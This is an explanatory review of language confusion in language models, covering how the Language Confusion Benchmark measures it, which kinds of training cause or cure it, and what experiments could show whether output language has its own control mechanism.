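# Language confusion in adapted language models, and whether output language has its own control mechanism

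## What is language confusion, and how is it measured?

Language confusion occurs when a language model produces output in a language that the user neither asked for nor implied. For example, a model will sometimes answer an Arabic question in English, and even a correct answer may then be useless to the person who asked. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko et al., 2024) named the problem and introduced the first standard test for it.

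Language confusion can affect all or part of an answer. In full-response confusion, the whole answer is in the wrong language, as in the Arabic case. In line-level confusion, some lines are in Arabic and others in English. In word-level confusion, a stray English word or phrase appears in an Arabic sentence. The wrong language is often English, but not always. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning (2025)* used only English data to make Qwen2, a multilingual model from the Chinese company Alibaba, forget certain material. Afterwards, the model gave most of its answers in Chinese, whatever the language of the question.

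Bilingual people also mix languages, on purpose and according to habits that their listeners share, which linguists call code-switching. A model that imitates this is not making a mistake. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, list ordinary cases: English abbreviations and product names in a Chinese text, program code, and a language lesson that explains a foreign phrase. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SASFT*, call the faulty kind "unexpected code-switching". Whether an English word is unexpected, and therefore an error, depends on the answer it appears in, so a rule that allows only one language per response would also penalize good answers.

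### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. To choose the next token, it turns each token so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The feed-forward part consists of thousands of small units called neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the incoming vector by pushing the vector in a particular direction. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream. Many experiments on the causes of language confusion measure this total partway through the model, or change it and observe the effect on the output.

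After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The score is the dot product of the final vector and a vector the model stores for that token, so it increases as their directions become more similar. All languages share one vocabulary, so every token is a candidate at every step, whatever language the answer is in. Zhang and colleagues count 94,666 tokens in Latin script and 27,658 in Chinese or Japanese characters among the 151,936 tokens of the Qwen3 models.

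To get probabilities from the logits, the model divides each logit by a number called the temperature, raises *e* to the result, and scales the outcomes so that they sum to 1. Nucleus sampling, a common procedure, then keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities reach a set total, such as 0.75, and draws one of them at random. Marchisio and colleagues illustrate this with five candidates to follow "the quick brown". "Fox" has a logit of 0.75, and the Chinese word for fox has −0.20. At temperature 1, "fox" gets a probability of 0.365 and the Chinese word 0.141. The Chinese word is the fourth of the four tokens needed to reach 0.75, and after rescaling the model picks it about 16% of the time. At temperature 0.3, the probability of "fox" is 0.775, which exceeds the 0.75 cutoff by itself, so the model keeps only "fox" and cannot pick the Chinese word.

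Real models partly follow this pattern. The same researchers tested Command R, a model made by their employer, Cohere, in six languages with non-Latin scripts. After excluding responses with a whole line in the wrong language, they found that 97.2% of the rest had no stray English words at temperature 0, where the model always picks the top-scoring token, compared with 86.5% at temperature 1. Some errors therefore occur even without random sampling.

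Training on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn a base model into an adapted model by training it on instructions and good answers (instruction tuning), continuing the original training on new text, applying reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, or merging the weights of several models. Nearly every chatbot is an adapted model. Adaptation can increase or reduce language confusion, and the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 showed far more of it than their base versions.

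### The Language Confusion Benchmark

Marchisio and colleagues' test covers 15 languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. It has two settings. In the monolingual setting (2,600 prompts), the user writes in one language, which implies that the answer should be in the same language. In the cross-lingual setting (4,500 prompts), the user writes in English and asks for an answer in one of the other 14 languages.

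Most of the prompts come from public collections. The researchers added new ones written by native speakers of French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean, and a set of complex English prompts with a median length of 159 words, compared with 15 to 18 in the other cross-lingual sets. They removed prompts that call for a single word, a list, code or formulas, because language identification software works badly on such text. The benchmark uses fastText, a text classifier, to identify the language of each line of a response, and excludes lines of four words or fewer.

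The main score is the line-level pass rate (LPR), the share of responses in which every line is in the desired language. The word-level pass rate (WPR) looks only at the responses that passed on lines, and gives the share of those that contain no stray word. The language confusion pass rate (LCPR) is the harmonic mean of the two:

LCPR = 2 × LPR × WPR ÷ (LPR + WPR)

Suppose a model gives 100 responses, of which 60 pass the line-level check, and 54 of those 60 also pass the word-level check. LPR is then 60%, WPR is 54 ÷ 60 = 90%, and LCPR is 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 72%. Only 54 of the 100 responses pass both checks, so LCPR is not the share of responses that are free of confusion. It is useful because it stays low when one rate is very low, even if the other is high. For example, a model that answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and the other in pure Arabic has an LPR of 1% and a WPR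 of 100%, which gives an LCPR of about 2%.

Under LPR, a ten-line answer fails if even one line is in the wrong language. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) therefore also reports line-level accuracy, the share of lines in the right language, which would be 90% for that answer. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) averages the error separately over tokens, lines and whole responses. LPR is useful when one line in the wrong language would ruin an answer, while line- and token-level scores show how much of the output is in the wrong language.

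Word-level detection is the weakest part of the benchmark. It checks languages in non-Latin scripts only for words from an English dictionary, and languages in Latin script only for characters from other scripts. It can therefore miss a Chinese character in an Arabic sentence or a Spanish word in a German one. Zhang and colleagues chose not to use the benchmark because some of its prompts call for natural code-switching and its detector makes mistakes.

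Other gaps come from the set-up. Responses stop at 100 tokens, so a language switch later in a long answer isn't counted. Models cut text into tokens differently, so 100 tokens hold more text for some models than for others. Every prompt is a single turn, which leaves out conversations where the user changes language halfway.

None of the scores depends on whether the answer is right, so fluent nonsense in the requested language gets full marks and a correct answer in the wrong language gets none. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) measured language and correctness separately. The researchers gave five small models 500 English trivia questions, each preceded by a Hindi sentence telling the model to ignore that sentence. Llama-3.1-8B used Hindi's Devanagari script in 58% of its answers, while the other four models did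 so in 1.2% or less. Llama had correctly answered 148 of the questions where it switched when the Hindi sentence was absent. The researchers checked its switched answers to these 148 by hand and found that 120 were still right.

So the content of an answer can survive a change in how the model writes it. But the test was easy, because the required answers were short phrases. The researchers' examples are place names such as "Colombia" spelled out in Devanagari, and a name survives a change of script more easily than an explanation would.

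### How common the failure is

The scores from 2024 are now out of date. In the monolingual setting, Marchisio and colleagues found an average LPR of 46.0% for the chat version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The Llama 2 version passed on 0.3% of Arabic prompts and on no Korean ones, rates too low to be explained by sampling chance. OpenAI's GPT-4o already scored 98.9%, and Llama 3.1 reached 99.0%. Both did worse in the cross-lingual setting, where GPT-4o scored 92.4% and Llama 3.1 scored 81.4%. Much of the difficulty came from complex prompts. GPT-4o passed on 82.1% of those, compared with more than 97% in each of the simpler sets.

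By April 2025 most large models had similarly high scores. *Command A (2025)*, the technical report on a later Cohere model, gives cross-lingual LPRs for nine models. Command A scored 93.0%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 91.8%, GPT-4o 88.9% and Mistral Large 2 only 75.9%. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower than in the original study, perhaps because the version or settings differed, so gaps of a few points between models mean little.

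Detectors that look for single characters still find language confusion, but at lower rates. Zhang and colleagues had 14 commercial chat models translate English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, and kept only sentences whose reference translation contained no Latin letters. Any Latin letter in the output was therefore probably an error. Claude Sonnet 4 produced one in 0.35% of its translations, GPT-5-Chat in 0.67% and Qwen3-235B in 5.07%. Unwanted Chinese or Japanese characters appeared in 0.00%, 0.57% and 2.27% respectively. This method cannot distinguish languages that share a script, such as Spanish and English. Deng and colleagues also searched by script, testing several small open models after ordinary fine-tuning. The two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B put unwanted Chinese into roughly 0.5% to 1.2% of their responses.

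The measured rate of language confusion depends heavily on whether English words count as errors. In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on benchmark prompts that call for answers in Chinese, Arabic, Korean or Japanese. They counted a response as clean only if it had no words in the wrong language. When they tolerated English words, 96.1% of monolingual and 93.7% of cross-lingual responses were clean. When they counted any English as an error, the figures fell to 83.5% and 43.9%. Much of that English is probably technical vocabulary or section headings that readers would accept, so the true rate of confusion lies between the two counts.

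The benchmark's 15 languages are all widely written, and results differ for languages that are not. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested five frontier models from early 2026 on long-form writing in 141 languages, sorted into six classes by the amount of data available. All five models almost always stayed in the requested language in the class with the most data, and they performed similarly to one another in the next three. They differed more in the two classes with the least data, where the share of text in the requested language was as follows:

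| Model | Poorest class (14 languages) | Second-poorest class (68 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The detector causes part of the shortfall. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran their identification tool, GlotLID, on genuine text in the lowest-resource class, it gave the exact language code for only 90% of the samples. The two best scores in that column may therefore be close to what flawless text would get, but 0.70 and 0.74 are well below it. These failures are also harder to interpret than an English answer to an Arabic question, because a model that drifts out of a language with little training data may have failed to select that language or may barely be able to write it.

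The same researchers estimate that ChatGPT answers in the wrong language more than 40 million times a day. They multiply two billion daily queries by GPT-4o's failure rate on the benchmark, which they put at 2% to 4%. This assumes the benchmark's prompts are representative of what people type, which nobody has shown, so the estimate is best treated as a rough guess.

Weak command of a language does not seem to fully explain confusion. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave six models of at most 4 billion parameters four worked examples in one language and then a task in another. They compared the models' performance on classification, reasoning and knowledge tasks with how well the models kept to the right language on the benchmark. They found a moderate relationship for some tasks, but it was not consistent across tasks or models, and they concluded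 that confusion is a distinct problem.

One explanation, the separate-control account, is that a model works out what to say using machinery shared across its languages, while a distinct, weakly trained mechanism selects the output language. The question to be tested is whether models contain such a mechanism or whether the choice of language is inseparable from the content at every stage of processing.

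## Which kinds of training cause language confusion, and which remove it?

Researchers encountered language confusion years before it had that name. Most labelled training data is in English, so they often train a multilingual model on a task in English and then use it for the same task in other languages. This works well when the answer is a label, such as whether a review is positive or negative, but when the answer is a text, the model often writes it in English. Earlier papers called this accidental translation, source language hallucination or catastrophic forgetting.

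### Training on a single language

Vu, Barua and colleagues studied language confusion in mT5, a Google model pretrained on 101 languages, in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation* (2022). They trained it to summarize English how-to articles, then gave it articles in 17 other languages. The smallest version, with 300 million parameters, wrote no Russian when summarizing Russian articles. The largest, with 13 billion, wrote Russian 57.5% of the time.

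The researchers also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a short series of vectors placed in front of the input. This raised the two rates to 10.1% and 84.4%, but more English still appeared as training went on. Training all the weights made this happen much faster. After 5,000 of 100,000 training steps, more than 60% of the characters in the largest model's summaries of Russian and Thai articles were already ASCII (unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation).

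Summaries that mixed languages often still conveyed the right content. Two of the researchers, native speakers of Vietnamese and Hindi, each read 50 summaries per method. Many summaries from the fully trained model switched between English and Vietnamese or Hindi, sometimes several times in a sentence, but a bilingual reader could follow them. After mentally translating the English words, the Vietnamese speaker thought these summaries were about as good as the prompt-tuned ones.

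Vu and colleagues greatly reduced language confusion by replacing 1% of the training examples with unlabelled text in the target languages and training the model to fill in missing passages. This text contained no summaries, yet it increased output in the right language in every condition. The summaries themselves did not always improve. With prompt tuning, French and Vietnamese summaries got worse even though more of them were in the right language.

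The same team also tried to build a separate language control into the prompt. They trained 50 vectors for each language and 50 for each task, using seven text-reconstruction tasks in 18 languages. They then taught the model to summarize in English while holding the English vectors fixed. To summarize a Thai article, for example, they replaced the English vectors with the Thai ones. The model then wrote in the right language more often, but its summaries improved only where confusion had been severe. A language control can therefore work as a replaceable part. The result doesn't show that a model develops such a control by itself, because the researchers trained the parts to be separate.

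### Does training erase the difference between languages?

*Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?* (Li and Murray, 2023) proposes that training on one language makes the model represent sentences in all languages too similarly, so it loses information about which language it is reading. This explanation differs from "catastrophic forgetting", which suggests that the model has lost the ability to write other languages.

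In mT5, an encoder turns the input into vectors, and a decoder writes the output from them. Li and Murray averaged the encoder's vectors for a sentence, did the same for its translation, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. This similarity rose as they trained the model on English examples.

The rise helps with classification. An English sentence and its French translation need the same label, so a model that represents them identically can apply what it learned in English to French. But English and French summaries should share almost no words. Li and Murray found that the correct outputs for a text and its translation are identical 100% of the time for paraphrase detection and 0.13% of the time for summarization in five languages, where the few matches are mainly numbers and names. If the encoder produced identical vectors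 for an English article and its French translation, the decoder would have to write the same summary for both, and at least one would be in the wrong language.

Li and Murray then trained the model on two languages instead of one, keeping the total amount of data the same. In one test, they trained it to write titles for German stories and gave it French ones. A language classifier's average confidence was 67.7% that the titles were in German, the training language, and 20.5% that they were in French. When they replaced part of the German data with Chinese, the figures were 9.8% for German and 88.2% for French. They say their method reduces accidental translation by 68%, which seems to refer to this rise of about 68 percentage points in the classifier's confidence that the titles were in French.

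The evidence that similarity causes the failure is weaker than the evidence for the remedy. Similarity and performance had rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.91 across classification tasks, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. Across three writing tasks, the correlations were between −0.33 and −0.39, so similarity accounts for only a small part of the variation there. Li and Murray also tried keeping the saved version of the model with the lowest similarity instead of the one that did best in English. This raised story-completion scores by an average of 4.3 points on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference text. But similarity tends to rise during training, so part of the gain may come from stopping training earlier.

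There is also a simpler explanation for why a second language helps. If every training answer is in German, the model can fit the data by always writing German. Once some answers are in Chinese, that no longer works, but the model can still fit the data by answering in the language of the input. This explanation doesn't require the encoder to lose any information about language.

The two explanations have different implications for the separate-control account. If Li and Murray are right, the information about the input language is lost before the decoder starts generating text, so even a perfect mechanism for selecting the output language couldn't use it. If the simpler explanation is right, the information is still there, but the model has learned to ignore it.

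### How hard the training pushes

*Key ingredients for effective zero-shot cross-lingual knowledge transfer in generative tasks* (Chirkova and Nikoulina, 2024) compared the proposed remedies for language confusion under the same conditions. The researchers trained mT5 and a similar model, mBART, on English news summarization and question answering, then tested them in other languages. The remedies included freezing the decoder, training only small added modules, mixing in text in the target languages, and using several training languages.

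Lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was the most effective change. It almost eliminated output in the wrong language, even when all the weights were trained on English alone. With a low rate and preliminary training on continuing multilingual text, mT5 wrote 99.7% of its summaries in the right language. As the learning rate rose, the models first mixed languages and then wrote entirely in English. None of the more elaborate methods consistently beat simple training at a well-chosen rate.

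High learning rates gave slightly better results in English, so the English answers they produced to non-English questions might have had better content despite being in the wrong language. Chirkova and Nikoulina checked for this and found no such advantage. In this case, a lower learning rate produced answers in the right language without reducing their quality.

Still, a low learning rate is probably not always enough to prevent language confusion. Li and Murray used a rate of 0.00007, close to the 0.0001 that Chirkova and Nikoulina chose for an mT5 model of the same size, but Li and Murray's model still wrote mostly German titles for French stories. The tasks and data differed, so the comparison is rough.

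mBART starts each output with a code for the desired language. Chirkova and Nikoulina had guessed that this would help the model stay in that language, but they found no clear benefit. A version of mBART with further training in translation often wrote in the wrong language despite the code.

### Instruction tuning of chat models

Chat models showed the same failure on a larger scale. Marchisio and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on prompts in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese. The line-level pass rate (LPR) fell from 98.5% to 6.0% for Llama 2 70B and from 94.7% to 12.1% for Llama 3 70B, but rose from 85.9% to 99.6% for Command R.

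A high LPR shows that a base model can write the language and tends to stay in it, but not that it can answer a user in that language. A base model only continues text, so it tends to follow a Korean question with more Korean, whether or not that answers the question. Marchisio and colleagues note that the Command R base model often translated a question instead of answering it. They tested that model using bare prompts with no added instructions or examples, but don't say how they prompted the Llama base models.

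This habit of continuing the prompt hurts performance when the user asks in English for an answer in another language. The Command R base model had a pass rate of only 1.1% on such prompts. Five worked examples, none in the requested language, raised the rate to 95.0%. Adding examples changes no weights, so the base model could already follow a request for a language once the examples made clear that it was supposed to answer.

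Examples can also make language confusion worse. A single example in another language reduced the finished Command R's score from 98.6% to 68.3% on prompts where the answer should be in the user's language. With that example, the model passed on only 5.5% of English prompts.

Meta hasn't published the data it used to tune Llama, so comparing the base and chat versions can't show which part of the tuning caused the confusion. Marchisio and colleagues therefore ran their own tests on the Command R base model. They tuned one copy on English instructions alone and another on a mixture with 10% multilingual data, most of it machine-translated. They then applied preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. This data was all English for the first copy and half multilingual for the second. The table shows LPR and the word-level pass rate (WPR).

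| Command R base model | LPR, same language as user | WPR, same language as user | LPR, language requested in English | WPR, language requested in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 86.2% | 98.7% | 1.1% | 100.0% |
| English instructions | 77.8% | 96.2% | 78.3% | 91.7% |
| English instructions and preferences | 74.3% | 90.9% | 85.7% | 87.4% |
| Multilingual instructions | 98.3% | 95.5% | 78.2% | 90.0% |
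| Multilingual instructions and preferences | 98.9% | 93.4% | 89.4% | 86.9% |

On average, tuning only on English instructions made the model worse at answering in the user's language, but the effect varied widely by language. The model's line-level pass rate (LPR) fell from 94.9% to 54.1% in Arabic and from 92.0% to 64.0% in Turkish, while it rose from 74.0% to 96.0% in Italian and from 68.1% to 82.0% in Chinese. Including a small share of multilingual data in the tuning nearly eliminated line-level confusion.

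English-only data can't fully explain Llama's failure. On the six languages compared earlier, both stages of English tuning lowered the Command R base model's average from 85.9% to 65.0%, a loss of 21 points, while the two Llama models lost 83 and 93 points. Something else must differ, perhaps the amount of tuning, the learning rate or how much of each language the base model had seen. Chirkova and Nikoulina's results make the learning rate a plausible cause, but nobody has tested it on Llama in this way.

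#### English tuning helped with explicit requests

Tuning on English instructions raised LPR from 1.1% to 78.3% when the user named the desired language in English, and tuning on multilingual instructions did no better. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from learning to follow English instructions, including "Reply in French".

English tuning doesn't seem to make a model forget other languages. After both stages of English tuning, the model answered Hindi prompts in Hindi 46.0% of the time, but it answered in Hindi 87.7% of the time when an English prompt asked for it. For Turkish, the figures were 51.0% and 90.1%. The two sets of prompts differ, but the English ones include the benchmark's hardest questions, so easier prompts probably don't explain the gap. The model could still write Hindi, but English tuning had weakened the connection between a Hindi question and a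 Hindi answer.

#### Stray words increased in every run

All four tuned versions, including those tuned on multilingual data, had a lower WPR than the base model, and preference tuning lowered it further each time. Training that keeps whole lines in the right language evidently doesn't prevent single English words from appearing in them.

Marchisio and colleagues offer a possible reason. Preference tuning is supposed to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, but other researchers have found that it can make both less probable. Tokens that were rare or absent in the training answers then become relatively more probable, and some of them belong to other languages. Marchisio and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit the behaviour of Qwen2. That model drifted into Chinese after it was trained to forget material in English, and this kind of training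 also makes certain English answers less probable.

### Adding and subtracting weights

Developers can also adapt a model by arithmetic on its weights. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, started from three related models: a Llama 2 base model, its English-centred chat version, and a copy of the base model with further pretraining on Chinese text. They subtracted the base model's weights from those of the chat model and added the difference to the Chinese model:

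chat vector = weights of chat model − weights of base model

new model = weights of Chinese model + chat vector

The calculation applies to each weight separately. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the chat model and 0.42 in the Chinese model, it becomes 0.42 + (0.53 − 0.50) = 0.45 in the new model. The aim is to get a Chinese chatbot without instruction tuning in Chinese.

The new models followed instructions, but some often answered in English. Huang and colleagues tried halving the chat vector on two models, one with Chinese pretraining only and one with Chinese instruction tuning as well. GPT-4 scored the answers to general questions out of 10.

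| Chinese model | Chat vector | General answers in Chinese | Safety answers in Chinese | Score for general answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Full | 65.0% | 20.9% | 7.07 |
| Pretraining only | Half | 100% | 99.9% | 4.61 |
| With instruction tuning | None | 100% | 100% | 7.58 |
| With instruction tuning | Full | 66.3% | 48.1% | 7.86 |
| With instruction tuning | Half | 100% | 100% | 7.89 |

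For the model with only Chinese pretraining, halving the vector stopped the language confusion but also removed much of the model's ability to follow instructions. The share of unsafe responses to prompts about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. The chat vector thus contains both chat skills and a tendency to answer in English, and scaling down the whole vector weakens both, though not at the same rate. In the model that had also been instruction-tuned in Chinese, adding half the vector still improved the answers slightly and caused no language confusion.

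How much confusion English-centred chat training carried over also depended on the model that received the vector. With the full vector, another Chinese model, which the researchers had pretrained themselves, answered 62.6% of safety prompts in Chinese, and 100% when they had first tuned it on Chinese instructions. A Korean model with the full vector answered all the general questions in Korean.

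#### A separate model for language control

In *Task Arithmetic for Target Language Expansion in Speech Translation*, Cheng, Futami and colleagues (2024) used similar arithmetic to combine translation skills. They trained one copy of SpeechGPT, a model that processes both speech and text, to translate spoken English into German, and another to translate it into French. They then calculated how training had changed each copy's weights, scaled each change by a number chosen through testing, and added both to the original model.

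The combined model often confused its two languages, producing the wrong language in 17.97% of translations when the instruction asked for German and 13.94% when it asked for French. This is unsurprising because each copy had only translated into one language, so it could learn its task without using the part of the instruction that named the language.

Cheng and colleagues then trained a third copy for language control. Their model first writes the English speech as text, then a label such as "German:", and then the translation. The third copy learned to write only the English text and the correct label. Adding its weight changes to the other two reduced wrong-language output to 0.81% for German but only to 9.66% for French. The German translations' score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations that runs from 0 to 100, rose from 11.75 to 15.52. The French score rose only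 from 17.46 to 17.73.

The control model had little effect on translation models that didn't confuse languages, so most of the benefit probably came from selecting the right language. It was especially useful with a different merging method that discards small weight changes. That method alone produced almost worthless translations, with BLEU scores of 0.36 and 0.00. Adding the control model raised the scores to 16.41 and 20.22. Much of the ability to translate must still have been in the merged weights, even though the model couldn't use it without the control model.

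The experiment shows that a developer can add language control to this system separately, since the researchers fixed the choice of language by adding a component that had learned nothing else about translation. The component writes a visible label, and the translation then follows that label much as it would follow a word in the prompt. Ordinary chat models write no such label, so the experiment does not show that they have a separate internal mechanism for choosing the output language.

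### Training models to reason in Greek

Many recent models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, often in English whatever language the user writes in. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, tried to change this for Greek in four open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA. Before tuning, none of 1,000 reasoning texts was in Greek, even when the question was.

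Researchers tuned the models on about 118,000 examples, half of which included written reasoning. Another model generated nearly all of this reasoning by solving each problem afresh in Greek, and the researchers kept only the solutions that reached the known answer. After tuning, the models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time.

Accuracy hardly changed in the best of 15 tuned versions, which scored 76.5% on a set of Greek problems, compared with 77.2% before tuning. The language of the reasoning was much more stable across training runs than accuracy. The researchers trained one version three times, changing only the random seed, which affects the initial values of the trained weights and the order of the examples. The model reasoned in Greek all three times, but its scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%.

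Even when a user explicitly told a tuned model to think in English, it did so less than half the time. The reasoning examples were in Greek, so probably few or none paired a question in one language with an instruction to use another. Further training with reinforcement learning raised compliance by 9.1 percentage points, less than the researchers' target.

### What the output language depends on

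A model can infer the desired output language from the language of the question or get it from an explicit instruction, and training can strengthen either ability without the other. Tuning the Command R base model on English made it less likely to answer in the language of the question but much more likely to obey a request for a particular language. Models tuned on Greek nearly always reasoned in the language of the question but often ignored a request for English. These results are not directly comparable, because the two studies used different models and one measured answers while the other measured reasoning. Still, a model that answers a Korean question in English may be able to answer in Korean when asked to, so the fault may lie in how it uses the question to choose a language.

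Prompt tuning can also cause language confusion without damaging any mechanism that selects the output language. Vu and colleagues froze every weight of mT5 and trained only vectors added to the input, yet the model still drifted into English. If mT5 has such a mechanism, it was intact and responding to a different input.

The separate-control account fits much of this evidence. Training often changes the language of an answer while leaving its content usable, and small amounts of multilingual data can prevent the change. But a model without a separate mechanism for language could behave the same way. Even if all its layers process language and content together, English tuning could make English words slightly more probable at the start of an answer. Once the model has written a few English words, it is likely to continue in English, so a small initial change can put a whole answer into English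 without affecting its content. This could also explain why halving the chat vector raised the share of safety answers in Chinese from 20.9% to 99.9%.

The success of small amounts of data also doesn't prove that language control is weakly trained. Vu and colleagues (1%) and Marchisio and colleagues (10%) included this data in the same training that would otherwise have caused confusion. Their results show how little data can prevent confusion, but repairing a model that already has it may take much more. Determining whether language control is a separate mechanism, and where it is, requires experiments that measure or change what happens inside the model.

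## What would count as evidence for a separate control mechanism?

The separate-control account combines four claims, and most experiments test only one or two of them:

- Concepts are shared. The model uses largely the same machinery to represent a meaning, such as "water", in every language.
- Selection is separable. The output language can change while the content stays the same, and the reverse.
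- Selection is localised. It depends on a small, identifiable set of parts.
- Selection is weakly trained. The mechanism has had too little training to choose the right language reliably.

Each claim could be true without the others. A model could share concepts across languages but have no separate way to select a language, for example if the same neurons chose both the language and the exact word. Language selection could also be separable in a model with no shared concepts, such as an English model and a French model that have no components in common and are joined by a switch that controls only the language. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) considers whether a model has separate English and Swahili representations of a concept or one representation that it puts into words differently in each language.

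Language selection can be separable without being localised. Thousands of neurons throughout the model could each influence the language slightly and the content not at all. Conversely, one small group of neurons could control both, which would make selection localised but not separable. A separable, localised mechanism could also be well trained and still wrongly choose English, because English-only tuning had taught it to do so.

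Separate selection has a precedent in BIA+, a psychological model of bilingual reading in which words from all of a person's languages compete in one mental dictionary and a later system selects the output language. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) compares this with NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta whose output must begin with a code for the target language. NLLB-200 has separate selection by design, whereas a chat model would have to develop it through training. Selection may also involve more than one process. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) tests whether models determine the word order of a translation separately from the language of its words.

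### A toy model

A toy model shows how language could change independently of content. It is only an illustration, in which each token's logit is the sum of two scores:

logit = concept score + language score

Suppose the model is about to name a drink in French. "Water" has a concept score of 4 and "milk" has 1. French has a language score of 3, and English, the default, has 1. The logits are then 7 for "eau", 4 for "lait", 5 for "water" and 2 for "milk". Converting them to probabilities gives the first row of this table:

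| Situation | French score | English score | Probability of French | Probability of water, in either language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Tuning raises the English default | 3 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| An intervention adds 2 to French | 5 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The language part never changes the choice of concept. Because *e* raised to a sum is a product, the two parts separate into factors: *e*^(concept + language) = *e*^concept × *e*^language. The language factor is the same for "eau" and "lait", so it cancels out when the model chooses between them.

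Only the difference between the language scores affects the output. French at 0 and English at 1 would also give French a probability of 0.27. A model that answers in English may therefore have either a weak French signal or a strong English default, and we can't tell which from its output alone.

The toy model assumes separability, so it can't be evidence that separability holds. In a real model, the two scores might depend on each other. If a model could produce the French word for "water" but not the one for "thimble", switching it to French would also change which concepts it could express.

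### Five rival accounts

Chance sampling could cause language confusion in a model that works as intended. In the toy model, English has a 12% chance of being picked even before tuning. If every word were an independent draw, 72% of ten-word answers would contain at least one English word. But chance can't explain every error. Zhang and colleagues examined points where Qwen3-8B's candidates for sampling included a token from the wrong language. That token was the model's first choice 56.74% of the time. A token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time.

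Another possible cause is the set of vectors that the model stores for its output tokens. A logit depends on the length of the token's vector as well as its direction:

logit = length of final vector × length of token vector × cosine similarity

Suppose the final vector has length 10. A Thai token with length 1.0 and similarity 0.50 gets a logit of 5.0, while a Chinese token with length 1.3 and similarity 0.40 gets 5.2. The Chinese token scores higher even though its direction is less similar to the final vector's. Zhang and colleagues found that long vectors are more common in well-resourced scripts. In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens had vectors in the longest 5%, compared with 4.61% of Latin-script tokens and 0.14% of tokens in other scripts.

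Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this bias can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, which both have long vectors, or between two low-resource languages. It also can't easily explain why the English-tuned Command R model wrote Hindi far more often when an English prompt asked for it than when the question was in Hindi, since the stored vectors were the same in both cases.

The third rival is Li and Murray's proposal that tuning on one language erases the model's information about which language it is reading. The fourth is weak competence, where the model selects the right language but can't write it well enough, so it gives English words a higher probability than the correct ones. The fifth is that knowledge of each language is spread through the whole network and mixed with content, so there is no separate mechanism.

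More than one account may be true. For example, chance could cause stray words, while a fault in language selection could switch whole answers into English.

### What each account predicts

Four kinds of experiment can help distinguish these accounts. Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. Ablation removes the contribution of one part of the model, such as a neuron. Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model writes. Retraining changes the weights.

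| Account | Patching | Ablation | Steering | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate control | Language and content can move separately | Some cuts change only language, others only content | Restores the language and keeps the meaning | Changing the control parts is enough |
| Chance sampling | Little effect, as the right token usually leads already | No particular part causes the errors | Helps by widening that lead | Helps by making the model more certain |
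| Output-vector bias | The bias remains after any patch | Equalising vector lengths removes errors | Poorly resourced scripts need a stronger push | Changing the output vectors is enough |
| Lost language identity | Vectors from before tuning restore the language | Removing input-language signals changes little | Works by supplying the missing signal | A second training language prevents the loss |
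| Weak competence | The language changes but the text is poor | Suppressing English leaves poor text | The language is right but the text is poor | Needs much more text in the language |
| Spread-out knowledge | Language and content move together | Most cuts harm both | Changing the language distorts the meaning | Needs changes throughout the network |

Successful steering fits four of the six accounts, so it counts mainly against weak competence and spread-out knowledge. Patching can be more informative if the two runs differ in both language and content. Suppose researchers copy a vector from a run that is about to produce "Milch" (German for "milk") into one that is about to produce "eau" (French for "water"). If the output becomes "Wasser" (German for "water"), only the language has moved, and if it becomes "lait" (French for "milk"), only the content has. "Milch" would mean that both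 moved, perhaps because the vector already contained the finished answer. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, use this kind of design on a model that answers questions about images. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) patches vectors from successful translations into failing ones.

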